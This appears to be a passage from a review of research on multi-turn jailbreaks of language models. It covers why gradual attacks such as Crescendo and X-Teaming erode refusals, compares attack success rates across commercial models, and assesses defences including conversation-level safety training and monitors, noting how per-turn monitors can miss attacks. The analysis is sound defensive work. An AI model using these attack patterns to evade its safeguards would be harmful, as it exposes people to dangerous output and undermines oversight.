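Zhao and colleagues then added a question to harmless requests, asking the model whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harm direction tended to make the model answer yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction still tended to produce a no. The model can therefore register harm without refusing, and some single-turn jailbreaks worked by weakening the refusal signal while leaving much of the harm signal intact.

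As with written reasoning, if the model complies and shows no internal harm signal, that suggests mismatched generalization. If it complies despite the signal, that suggests a competing aim, but mismatched generalization could still be the cause, because the link between registering harm and refusing might not carry over to new kinds of conversation.

### Whether the conversation comes to look harmless

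*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, a Microsoft paper, studies five successful Crescendo conversations that its researchers conducted by hand. They used Llama-3-8B and a version of it protected by circuit breakers. For each model, they trained a probe on harmful and harmless single-turn exchanges. The probes classified new single-turn examples with more than 99% accuracy.

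They then kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how many of the preceding turns the model received. As they included more turns, the probe tended to label fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. The share usually fell most when they added just one earlier turn. It rose considerably when they replaced the whole history with a direct request for the same material.

In the bookshop example, the model might represent the sentence naming the lighthouse keeper as a forbidden disclosure after a blunt question, but as ordinary talk about books after a long discussion of friendship.

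Evidence is mixed on whether the model's own replies cause this shift. When the team stopped the model from using its earlier replies while it processed its last one, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose in some conversations and barely changed in others. Presenting the entire history as one user message gave almost the same results as the real conversation, so the content of the history evidently mattered more than whether the model had written it.

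These interventions show what changes the activations, but not that the change makes the model comply. The team acknowledges that the probe may also have detected some other difference between single-turn and multi-turn text. The result is consistent with mismatched generalization, but it comes from five conversations and one small model family from 2024.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026), a newer study, appears to contradict it. Husieva and Alvarez tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using Crescendo, X-Teaming and the attack that Ren and colleagues built from ordinary questions. They compared conversations that pursued harmful goals with ones that pursued harmless goals on matching topics. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher along the harm direction than a randomly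 chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 means the direction separates the two kinds of conversation no better than chance.

The measure rose from the early turns to the late ones and was generally highest when the model had the full history. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by suppressing the model's internal representation of harm. They also found that the harm direction was only weakly aligned with their stand-in for refusal, a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. These results are correlational because they didn't alter any activations. They suggest that the measure may have risen simply because later messages stated the harmful purpose more openly.

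The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. The Microsoft team applied a probe trained on single-turn examples to the model's final reply. Husieva and Alvarez got their clearest results at the user's message, using directions learned from multi-turn attacks. A book-club conversation might produce a recognisable internal pattern that differs from the one produced when a customer asks outright who did it. A model that learned to refuse blunt questions might then fail to refuse in the book-club conversation, which would be a case of mismatch.

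A conflict could also produce the weak alignment between harm and refusal if the pressure to continue the conversation suppressed only refusal. Researchers could investigate this by strengthening the multi-turn harm signal during an attack and checking whether the model starts refusing. Husieva and Alvarez recommend interventions of this kind for future work.

### Fading instructions and a drifting character

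A model may also follow its early instructions less closely as the transcript grows. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues gave two copies of the same model their own system prompts, such as an instruction to reply only in French, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. To test a copy at a given round, the researchers replaced the other copy's message with a set question, and a program scored whether the answer followed the instruction.

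Across 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, the model gradually stopped following its system prompt and began to adopt the instruction given to the other copy. The study found that these competing instructions did not explain the drift. GPT-3.5 also drifted, and although both models are old, the 2026 *SEQUOR* tests showed a similar decline.

Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that attention is responsible. When a transformer, the type of network behind these models, produces a token, it assigns each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The share that goes to a system prompt of s tokens is

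π(t) = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₛ

In one example, from one component of LLaMA2-7B, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost level within each reply and dropped sharply between turns. If the model spread its attention evenly, the share would decline smoothly, with a 100-token system prompt receiving 10% at token 1,000 and 5% at token 2,000.

The researchers acknowledge that this shows only that the two declines occur together. They also report that increasing attention to the system prompt balanced stability and general performance better than two other methods did. This suggests that attention affects how well a model keeps to its instructions, but it doesn't establish that fading attention caused the original drift.

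The explanation fits an instruction conflict in which a system prompt loses influence to later text. It fits refusals learned in training less well, because those depend on the model's parameters, which don't change during the conversation.

Drift from a trained character could affect those refusals too. For *The Assistant Axis*, a paper from Anthropic's fellows programme, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles. They averaged the activations for each role and compared them with those of the model's usual assistant character. This gave a direction, the Assistant Axis, with roles such as consultant and reviewer near one end and ghost and bard near the other.

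The researchers then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even though nobody was attempting a jailbreak. This may explain why, as OpenAI has reported, safeguards can weaken in long, distressing conversations.

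The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position. Movement along the axis didn't simply build up with length, and additional turns can restore refusals as well as weaken them. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B took on a corrupt role at the first turn and answered several unethical questions. After a run of ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs.

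Lu and colleagues tested whether drift is linked to harm by giving Qwen a role in the first turn and asking a harmful question in the second. The further Qwen's first reply was from the assistant end, the more harmful its second tended to be, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered, since Qwen gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, even though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

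The paper also has causal evidence. Preventing the activations of Qwen and Llama from moving too far from the assistant end reduced harmful replies to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on the four ability tests. However, each of those jailbreaks used a single request. The researchers replayed only a few longer conversations, in which the same restriction made the replies safer. None of the models was a leading commercial one, and all ran without step-by-step reasoning.

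Role-based attacks involve a conflict between instructions. The drift in emotional conversations looks more like a mismatch between training and deployment, if training established the assistant character mainly through ordinary tasks. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether the training data explained the drift.

### The first words of a reply

The probability that a model writes a particular reply y to a request x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

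P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Safety training can make a harmful reply very unlikely by lowering only the probabilities of its first few tokens. The bookshop assistant might almost never begin a reply with "The murderer is", but if it did, the name could be as likely to come next as it was before training.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, both small and now old, with their base models. The token probabilities they gave to harmful answers differed mostly in the first few tokens. Llama's chat version began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The opening also had a large effect on the base models. Llama's base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but this fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%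 when the researchers began its replies with a refusal phrase.

The same dependence on how an answer begins also makes the chat model vulnerable. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, Llama continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens in 57.0%. Qi and colleagues then trained it further on examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer after up to 100 tokens. The rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, while the model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

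This is good causal evidence, because changing the training changed the result. However, half the safety examples were ordinary refusals from the first word, so some of the improvement may have come from extra practice at refusing. The findings support both usual explanations, instruction conflicts and the gap between training and deployment. A model tends to continue an answer once it has begun, which conflicts with refusing, and the agreeable openings used in 2023 attacks exploited that conflict. Normal safety data also contain few refusals that start halfway through a harmful answer, because people rarely write them.

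Later work suggests that the weakness persists under standard methods but isn't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference training with a version that teaches in stages. The paper's measure of how strongly training suppresses harmful text, averaged over tokens 20 to 100 of a reply, rose from 3.3 with ordinary training to 9.0 with staged training across three models.

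Qi and colleagues tested single requests. In a conversation, the model starts a new reply at every turn, so it can still open with a refusal after several cooperative answers. But once the book-club host's reply has opened in character, safety training that affects only the first few tokens will do little. Researchers could test this by starting the model's last reply in a successful attack with a refusal phrase. If the model then kept refusing, the opening would have been the weak point.

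A model's activations can indicate that a reply is harmful even when the model is partway through writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted, partway through replies, the formatting tokens that normally come before an assistant's reply. Activations at the inserted tokens distinguished harmful from harmless replies more clearly the further the reply had gone. Activations at the reply's own tokens distinguished them much less clearly. In a real conversation, the same formatting tokens appear before every reply. If their activations carry a similar signal there, a multi-turn attack can succeed even though the model's activations indicate harm before it starts to write.

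## How models compare in resistance

Developers keep the parameters of most large commercial models secret, so researchers have to compare these models by attacking them and counting how often the attacks work.

In May 2026, Cisco, a networking company that also sells security products for AI systems, published a broad comparison called *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026). Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, counting one xAI model twice because they ran it with and without reasoning. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, 30,090 in total. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. This test had 1,456 conversations containing 6,986 attacks, nearly five per conversation. The multi-turn success rate is the share of those attacks that succeeded.

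| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.0% | 7.9% |

The single-turn rate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SC Media, a trade publication. The five models missing from the table are three other Claude models and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, with multi-turn rates between 12.2% and 13.5%.

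Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, which gives a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points for GPT-5.4 and three for the models near 12%. The true margins are probably wider, because attacks in the same conversation aren't independent. The six models between 11.2% and 13.5% are effectively tied, but chance can't explain the gap between them and Gemini 3 Pro.

### Why the two rankings differ

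Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had almost the same single-turn rate, but over several turns Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of the 15 models and Grok the highest. The single-turn results alone would have made them look equally safe.

Some of the increases on other models are about as large as repeated attempts alone would produce. If each reply from GPT-5.4 independently had a 2.7% chance of being harmful, at least one of ten replies would be harmful 24% of the time, close to the measured 24.7%. For Claude Opus 4.5, five replies with a 2.2% chance each would give 10.5%, compared with the measured 11.2%. This check is rough, but it means that the ninefold increase Cisco emphasises for GPT-5.4 could have come from extra attempts, without any weakness specific to conversations.

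The success rates for all three Amazon Nova models fell by 26 to 35 points. Repeated attempts can't explain this drop, because trying the same prompts more often can only raise a success rate or leave it unchanged. The two tests must differ in some other way.

One difference between the single-turn and multi-turn tests is their content. In the single-turn test, success rates were highest for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The multi-turn test used other categories, and success rates across all 15 models ranged from 3.7% for bomb threats to 61.3% for murder. Rates were also high for branded content (48.0%) and for getting a model to reveal its prompt (41.3%). An average over these categories depends on how many attacks fall into each, and it is a poor measure of how dangerous the successful replies were. Gibbs and colleagues (2024) matched each single-turn prompt to a multi-turn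 attack with the same goal, but Conley and Chang don't describe doing this.

Cisco's team also chose prompts partly for their high success rates. A prompt that has worked on one model may work on similar ones, which could put some developers' models at a disadvantage. The success labels came from Cisco's existing evaluation process. Conley and Chang didn't recheck them or give error rates for the judging of individual models.

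The test used five multi-turn strategies: role-play, misdirection through ambiguous context, reframing a refused request, splitting a request into parts, and gradual escalation. Average success rates ranged from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play. Within each strategy, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points, so success depended much more on the model than on the strategy.

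*SafeDialBench* (2025), an earlier test of multi-turn attacks, argues that different kinds of attack exploit nearly independent weaknesses, so a model can resist one kind and remain open to another. Cisco's results support this only in part. The more resistant models' resistance varied by strategy, but Grok without reasoning was highly vulnerable to all five strategies, which looks more like a general weakness.

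### What the Amazon results mean for the mismatch account

The Nova models seem at first to contradict the idea that multi-turn attacks exploit a gap in safety training. If that training consisted mostly of single messages, models should refuse less reliably in conversations. But on Nova Micro, 64.9% of the single prompts worked, compared with only 30.9% of the multi-turn attacks.

However, mismatched generalization can also occur in a single message. The most successful techniques in Cisco's single-turn test included impersonation and paraphrase. If Amazon's safety data covered ordinary conversations better than messages like these, the gap in coverage would be in the single-turn prompts. For example, a bookshop assistant might refuse to name a novel's murderer throughout a book-club discussion, but reveal the name to a customer who claims in one message to be the publisher.

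This explanation is hard to test without Amazon's training data. It also doesn't support the theory, because with it the theory could explain a rise or a fall equally well. The results do rule out the simple version of the theory, in which conversations are always less familiar to a model than single messages and therefore always more dangerous.

A lack of ability might also be responsible. Nova Micro and the two Lite models are among Amazon's smaller models, and a small model may lose track of a plan spread over several messages. Gibbs and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-3.5, which understood fewer of the multi-turn versions of their attacks. Every attack that worked on it over several turns also worked as a single message. Conley and Chang don't report whether the models they tested understood the attacks.

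An early refusal could also have helped, since it stays in the transcript and makes another refusal more likely. Or the requests may have been different. *MOCHA* (2025), which tests models with malicious coding requests, found that Amazon's Nova Pro, a larger model in the same family, was one of the two most resistant models it compared. This makes it harder to generalize about Amazon's models.

### Cisco's interest and its other studies

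In its announcement of the study, Cisco concludes that protection has to move outside the model, to filters and monitoring, and mentions its own product, AI Defense. Cisco therefore benefits if buyers believe no model is safe by itself. This is a reason to separate the measurements from the broader claims, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

One claim is that the gap between single-turn and multi-turn rates tends to be wider for developers whose public statements emphasise capability, and narrower for those that emphasise safety. This rests on only five companies, and grouping them is a matter of judgment. Models from the same developer also differ a great deal. GPT-5.4, for example, had twice the multi-turn rate of its Mini and Nano versions.

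Cisco had made the same claim about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested eight of them and found that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones. Multi-turn success rates ranged from 25.86% for Google's model to 92.78% for Mistral's, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. These rates overlap so much with those for closed models that openness alone doesn't seem to determine how well a model resists attacks.

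*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns in a test about biological weapons.

### Newer models under a five-turn limit

The models in Cisco's May study already have successors. Wei, Lee and Erichson, whose work on shortened conversations appeared in October 2026, also published success rates for six models, some only weeks or months old. They used 159 HarmBench requests and two automated attacks, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, with the same attacker model throughout. Each attack had five turns and counted as a success only if GPT-4o scored a reply 5 out of 5. The last column also counts failed attacks that succeeded when the researchers continued them from a shortened history.

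| Target model | X-Teaming, five turns | ActorBreaker, five turns | X-Teaming, after continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 8.2% | 33.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 15.1% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 11.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 26.4% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 37.1% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 32.7% | 95.6% |

The oldest model, Llama-3.3-70B, did worst against X-Teaming, and the newer models differ widely. Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer was about as resistant over five turns as OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models' rates were near 14%, with a margin of error of about five points on 159 requests, so their order is uncertain.

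The ranking also changes with the number of turns allowed. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest X-Teaming rate after five turns, but its rate more than doubled when the attacks continued, leaving Muse Glimmer with the lowest. This change in ranking could also be due to chance. The rise in Luna's rate matters more, because it shows that a model that looks resistant after five turns may comply with many more requests if the attacks continue. *SafeDialBench* reports that models' safety scores stayed stable for three or four turns and then fell sharply. A test limited to five turns would measure only the start of such a fall.

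The models in this table and Cisco's can't be ranked together, because no model appears in both to show how much harder one test was than the other. Wei, Lee and Erichson counted requests and used two published attacks, while Conley and Chang counted attacks under five broad strategies. The requests and judges also differed. GPT-5.4's 24.7% in one table and GPT-5.6 Luna's 13.8% in the other are therefore not evidence that OpenAI's models improved. A milder test could have produced the lower figure even if the newer model were less resistant.

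### Models that appear in two tests

Four of Cisco's configurations appear in MT-JailBench, where Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on 159 HarmBench requests with Crescendo, X-Teaming and an attack that combines parts of the two. They controlled the budget for every attack and used the same judge to score them all.

| Model | Cisco, all strategies | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
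| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 30.8% | 3.1% | 24.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 43.5% | 49.7% | 62.3% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.3% | 62.9% | 40.3% | 63.5% |

The two teams used different requests, attacks and judges, so the rates aren't comparable across their studies. But in every column, attacks succeeded much less often on the two Claude models than on Grok and Gemini, and the agreement between the studies is better evidence than either study alone. Whether Grok or Gemini is more resistant depends on the attack.

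Testing a model with only one attack can be misleading. X-Teaming succeeded on one of 159 requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, while Crescendo succeeded on 34. A developer who tested only with X-Teaming would have concluded that the model was almost immune. The combined attack was the most successful of the three on all 21 models except the two Claude models.

Across the 21 models, the combined attack's success rate ranged from 18.2% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99.4% on Ministral 3 8B, a small open model. It was 38.7% on GPT-5 and 84.3% on the older GPT-4o.

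An attack's success rate against the same model can also differ noticeably between similar tests. X-Teaming's rate on GPT-4o was 81.8% in this comparison and 71.7% in the same paper's limited-budget experiment. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Zhang and colleagues recorded 62.4% for X-Teaming, while Wei, Lee and Erichson recorded 67.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two papers share some researchers and both use HarmBench requests. Even when tests are this similar, a company shouldn't choose between models based on differences of five or ten points.

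### What developers report about their own models

Most major models come with a system card, in which the developer describes the model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. Developers can test a model before release and with its filters off, which outsiders usually can't. They also choose the tests and decide how much detail to report.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". OpenAI bases this on offline tests, internal and external attempts to jailbreak the model, and a new round of automated attacks. It also retested jailbreaks that had worked before. The overview gives no success rates for long conversations, so readers can't tell how large the improvement is or how often attacks still work.

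In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share of requests that Astra didn't refuse was about a fifth of Sol's. The tests cover only cyber requests, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they had more than one turn. The figures are also refusal rates, which aren't equivalent to attack success rates.

Anthropic makes more modest claims about multi-turn conversations in its recent system cards. In the Claude Opus 5 card, it describes the model's multi-turn behaviour as in line with that of Opus 4.8, though Opus 5's answers in harm-reduction contexts were sometimes longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. On a new multi-turn test about election integrity, Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline answers than Opus 4.8.

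Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 performed comparably to Sonnet 4.6 overall. The company had updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with how people misuse models. Updating a test makes it more realistic but makes its results harder to compare with those in older system cards. A developer can avoid this problem by running the old model on the new test and publishing both results.

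OpenAI compares Astra with Sol, and Anthropic compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, each on its own tests, so their statements can't be used to compare one company's models with the other's. A model can be safer than its predecessor and still be easier to jailbreak than a competitor's model.

### Reasoning

Developers often let customers switch a model's reasoning on or off. In Cisco's test, the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 88.3% to 43.5% with reasoning on. Infosecurity Magazine mistakenly reported that reasoning made Grok much more vulnerable, but Cisco's report and announcement both give the lower figure for the version with reasoning.

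The success rate of single-turn attacks on Grok also fell, but only by about 30%, compared with 51% for multi-turn attacks. The larger drop for multi-turn attacks makes sense if reasoning helps a model work out the purpose of a conversation from its parts. For example, a bookshop assistant that reasons might notice that a customer's last three questions have each ruled out a suspect in a mystery novel. Fu and colleagues similarly found that GPT-oss-20b recognised a hidden harmful purpose far more often at high reasoning effort than at low.

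The Grok result comes from a single comparison. Conley and Chang call their design comparative rather than causal, and they write only that reasoning is "associated with" the drop. The reasoning setting may also change things the customer can't see. For instance, xAI might have given the reasoning version different safety training.

However, Yang, Lee and colleagues found that more reasoning effort often raised the success rate of attacks. This may be because reasoning makes a model better at its task. When it complies, its answer may be more complete, so a judge that looks for detail will count more successes. Reasoning can also end in a plan for complying, as it did when Ren and colleagues attacked o1-preview.

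MT-JailBench confirms that reasoning doesn't guarantee resistance. The combined attack succeeded on 82.4% of requests to DeepSeek-V3.2 and 88.7% of those to Nemotron 3 Nano, both with reasoning on. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest attack success rate, ran with reasoning off. But the models were trained differently, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test any of them both with and without reasoning, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning either.

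A better test would attack several models that have adjustable reasoning, each at every effort level, with the same requests, attacker, judge and budget. It would need to measure how often a model fails to refuse separately from how useful its harmful answers are, because reasoning could make failures rarer but the harmful answers more useful. It would also need to include harmless requests, in case the model resists attacks by refusing more of everything.

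### The model and its filters

Conley and Chang say they measured the behaviour of "base models", meaning finished chat models without a customer's system prompt, content filters or other software, not the base models that pretraining produces.

Outsiders can't easily rule out that a filter is affecting a closed model's results. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results for commercial models may partly reflect safeguards around the model, such as the classifiers and monitoring that OpenAI uses with GPT-5 or the prompt filters that Google uses with Gemini 3 Pro. The same is true of Cisco's figures if the developers ran such safeguards on the interface that Cisco used. In that case, a low attack success rate could mean a resistant model or an effective filter, and either could change without the other.

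Conversely, a finished product may contain protections that a test of the interface misses. In both single-turn and multi-turn tests, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat website, made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the interface without a system prompt. A company that builds its own assistant on Opus 5 doesn't get those instructions unless it writes something similar.

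Protection can also differ between customers. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make its refusals more cautious for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A red team whose account had been flagged for earlier attacks might test a more cautious model than most customers use. Anthropic sets different limits for different models. It designed Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, with some exceptions for finding vulnerabilities in software.

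Amy Chang, who co-wrote Cisco's report, told Help Net Security that the base model "sets the floor on what any production system can achieve" (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*). She is right that a filter has less to catch if the model refuses well, but a product with a weak model and a good filter can be safer than one with a better model and a poor filter.

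For a fixed set of attacks, a rough formula is

product ASR = model ASR × share of harmful replies that the filter misses

In a hypothetical case based on Cisco's multi-turn rates, a filter that missed 10% of the harmful replies from GPT-5.4 would bring the product's rate to about 2.5%. A filter that missed half of those from Claude Opus 4.5 would bring that product's rate to 5.6%, even though Claude Opus 4.5 did better than GPT-5.4 without a filter. This calculation leaves out how attackers would respond. Attackers who know about a filter can look for harmful replies that get past it, which would raise the share it misses.

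### What a buyer or regulator can infer

A buyer can reasonably conclude that a low single-turn attack success rate doesn't establish how a model behaves over a conversation. The very large differences between models, such as those between Grok without reasoning and the Claude models, are also informative. Smaller differences are not, nor are differences between figures in different companies' system cards.

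Cisco deliberately chose difficult prompts and warns that the rates don't describe how common such failures are in practice. The study also left out harmless requests, so a model that refused every message would have had an attack success rate of zero in both tests, even though it would be useless as an assistant.

Cisco recommends that developers publish a separate attack success rate for each type of multi-turn strategy. It also recommends that they review a model before deployment if the success rate for any of the most effective single-turn techniques or content types rises by more than three points between releases. These checks are sensible, but they could miss new attacks that use other techniques.

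A third recommendation is to review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates differ by more than 15 points. The rule applies to eight of the 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate. It would not apply to a model on which 60% of attacks worked in both tests. A wide gap is a good reason to look into how the tests differ, but it doesn't measure safety, and a regulator would do better to set limits on the rates themselves.

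Conley and Chang point out that the EU's AI Act and the risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, both call for this general kind of testing but don't specify whether it should include multi-turn attacks. A regulator could require multi-turn tests and specify the budget and the judge. It could also require developers to state which filters and settings were active, since a company might otherwise test Grok with reasoning on and sell it with reasoning off.

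A bookshop choosing an assistant would learn most from testing the complete system it plans to run, with its own system prompt, filters and reasoning setting. The test should include more than one kind of multi-turn attack and many ordinary customer questions. The shop would also have to repeat the test when the provider updates the model, because Cisco's results describe the versions available in the first half of 2026.

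## Defences and their costs

A developer can defend against multi-turn jailbreaks by changing the model or by monitoring its conversations from outside. If the model fails to refuse because a conversation is unfamiliar, the developer can add similar conversations to the safety training. If it fails because it follows another instruction instead, the developer can train it to give that instruction less weight. An outside monitor can work whatever the cause, but it uses time and computing power and will sometimes stop a harmless conversation.

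### Safety training on whole conversations

Safety training usually corrects the reply that contains the harmful material. In a multi-turn attack, a reply that breaks no rule may lead to the harmful one several turns later. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method that also corrects these earlier replies.

An attacker model first learned to plan before each message. It then held conversations of up to five turns with the target model. Each of three training rounds used 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts. Both models learned from the results, so the target faced a stronger attacker each time.

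To train the target, the researchers took a turn from one of these conversations, produced two alternative replies, and let the conversation continue to its end from each. A reward model scored both endings for safety and helpfulness. Let R and R′ be the two scores, and let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the first reply relative to the second. With a constant η that controls how far the model may change, training minimises

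(Δ/η − (R − R′))²

Suppose the bookshop assistant can answer a question at turn two by describing the seaside setting or by hinting at an old friendship. The first answer leads to a pleasant chat without spoilers, which scores 0.9, while the second leads to the murderer's name three turns later, which scores 0.1. If η is 1, the training target multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by e^0.8, or about 2.2. Training therefore favours the first answer, even though neither answer reveals the ending.

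Guo, Li and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They compared it with MART, an earlier method that also alternates between attacking and retraining but uses single messages.

| Test | Zephyr: original | MART | MTSA | Llama 2: original | MART | MTSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of MTSA's attacker | 74.5% | 48.5% | 23.5% | 50.5% | 36.5% | 24.0% |
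| CoSafe, multi-turn (lower is safer) | 41.2 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 39.4 | 22.8 | 15.4 |
| BeaverTails, single-turn (lower is safer) | 24.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 21.5 | 15.0 | 10.4 |
| MT-Bench, general ability (higher is better) | 6.76 | 6.46 | 6.78 | 5.64 | 5.31 | 5.57 |

MTSA made both models safer with almost no loss of general ability, but it is less clear that the multi-turn form of the training was responsible. If it was, MTSA's lead over MART should be larger on multi-turn tests than on single-turn ones. On Zephyr, the lead was similar on both: MTSA cut the score on the multi-turn CoSafe test by 54% and MART cut it by 35%, while on the single-turn BeaverTails test the cuts were 53% and 37%. MTSA has a much larger lead against its own attacker, but it had trained against earlier versions of that attacker and MART had not. The results are therefore only weak evidence that MTSA works by closing a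 gap between training and deployment.

Zephyr also became more resistant to two published attacks that weren't part of its training. The success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5% for the attack that Ren and colleagues built from ordinary questions, and from 57.5% to 19.5% for RedQueen, another multi-turn attack. Training doesn't always carry over this well, as X-Teaming showed with a Llama 3 model trained on conversations from a single attack. Guo, Li and colleagues had taught their attacker several broad approaches, including role-play and dividing a request into parts, so the two published attacks may have resembled attacks Zephyr was trained on.

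The safety conversations that Rahman and colleagues released with X-Teaming give developers more varied attacks to train on. According to *TRACE* (2026), which presents another defence, existing multi-turn defences largely rely on matching the conversations in their training sets. TRACE's own training data also include harmless conversations on subjects close to harmful ones, and the system considers both an innocent and a hostile reading of the user's intent. For *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), people labelled conversations by type and severity of harm, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an explanation for each turn.

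It is unclear whether MTSA causes over-refusal, because the paper's table and text disagree. The paper uses XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. In the table, Zephyr's wrongful-refusal score falls from 0.283 to 0.231, but the text reports a 5.62% increase. MTSA also needs about 20% more tokens than training on only the last turn of each conversation. The paper gives 16.96%, apparently because it divides the increase by the new total instead of the old one.

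### Training on priorities

The best evidence that training models on which instructions take priority reduces jailbreaks comes from OpenAI's work on the instruction hierarchy. The training cut the success rate of paid human attackers to a third, but it had to include harmless requests to keep the model helpful.

A model that ranks the shop's instructions above the customer's still has to decide whether to believe a customer who claims to be the novel's editor. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) addresses this with a separate model that checks the user's intent, any unverified claims in the conversation, and whether the conversation is consistent. The separate model can block a request before the target model receives it.

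### How much a monitor can read

Suppose the novel has four suspects, and a customer has already asked the bookshop assistant where the vicar and the doctor were on the night of the murder. Her next message is "And the widow?" A filter that checks one turn at a time would let this question through and, if it also checks replies, would allow the answer that the widow was at a concert, since both look harmless in isolation. A filter that checks the whole conversation can detect that the answer would leave only the lighthouse keeper without an alibi.

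A monitor that sees the whole conversation can still fail if it combines the turns badly. *Cognitive Firewall* cites an analysis showing that averaging the risk of each turn can't be sufficient. If each alibi question has a risk of 1 out of 5, the average stays at 1 no matter how many the customer asks.

A monitor with a wider observation scope can act before the conversation ends. Li and colleagues suggest updating the risk estimate after each turn and escalating the case once the evidence crosses a threshold. They recommend that developers report a monitor's observation scope and the earliest point at which the harmful goal can be identified. They also recommend testing whether the monitor's decisions stay stable as more turns arrive.

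If the customer asks about each suspect in a new chat, the shop can find the pattern only by linking the chats, so it has to know which ones belong to the same person. The customer might use two accounts, and a family might share one. The shop will miss the attack if it links too few chats, but if it links too many, it may combine a father's question about the vicar with his daughter's question about the doctor and mistake two ordinary readers for one attacker.

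Linking also means keeping everyone's chats to find a few attackers. Those chats can reveal an illness, a religion or a family dispute, even if the customer only wanted a book. The shop could delete chats after a week, but an attacker could then avoid being linked by waiting more than a week between chats. It could also require customers to prove their identity, which would make linking more reliable but prevent anyone from asking questions anonymously.

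### Adding up risk over a conversation

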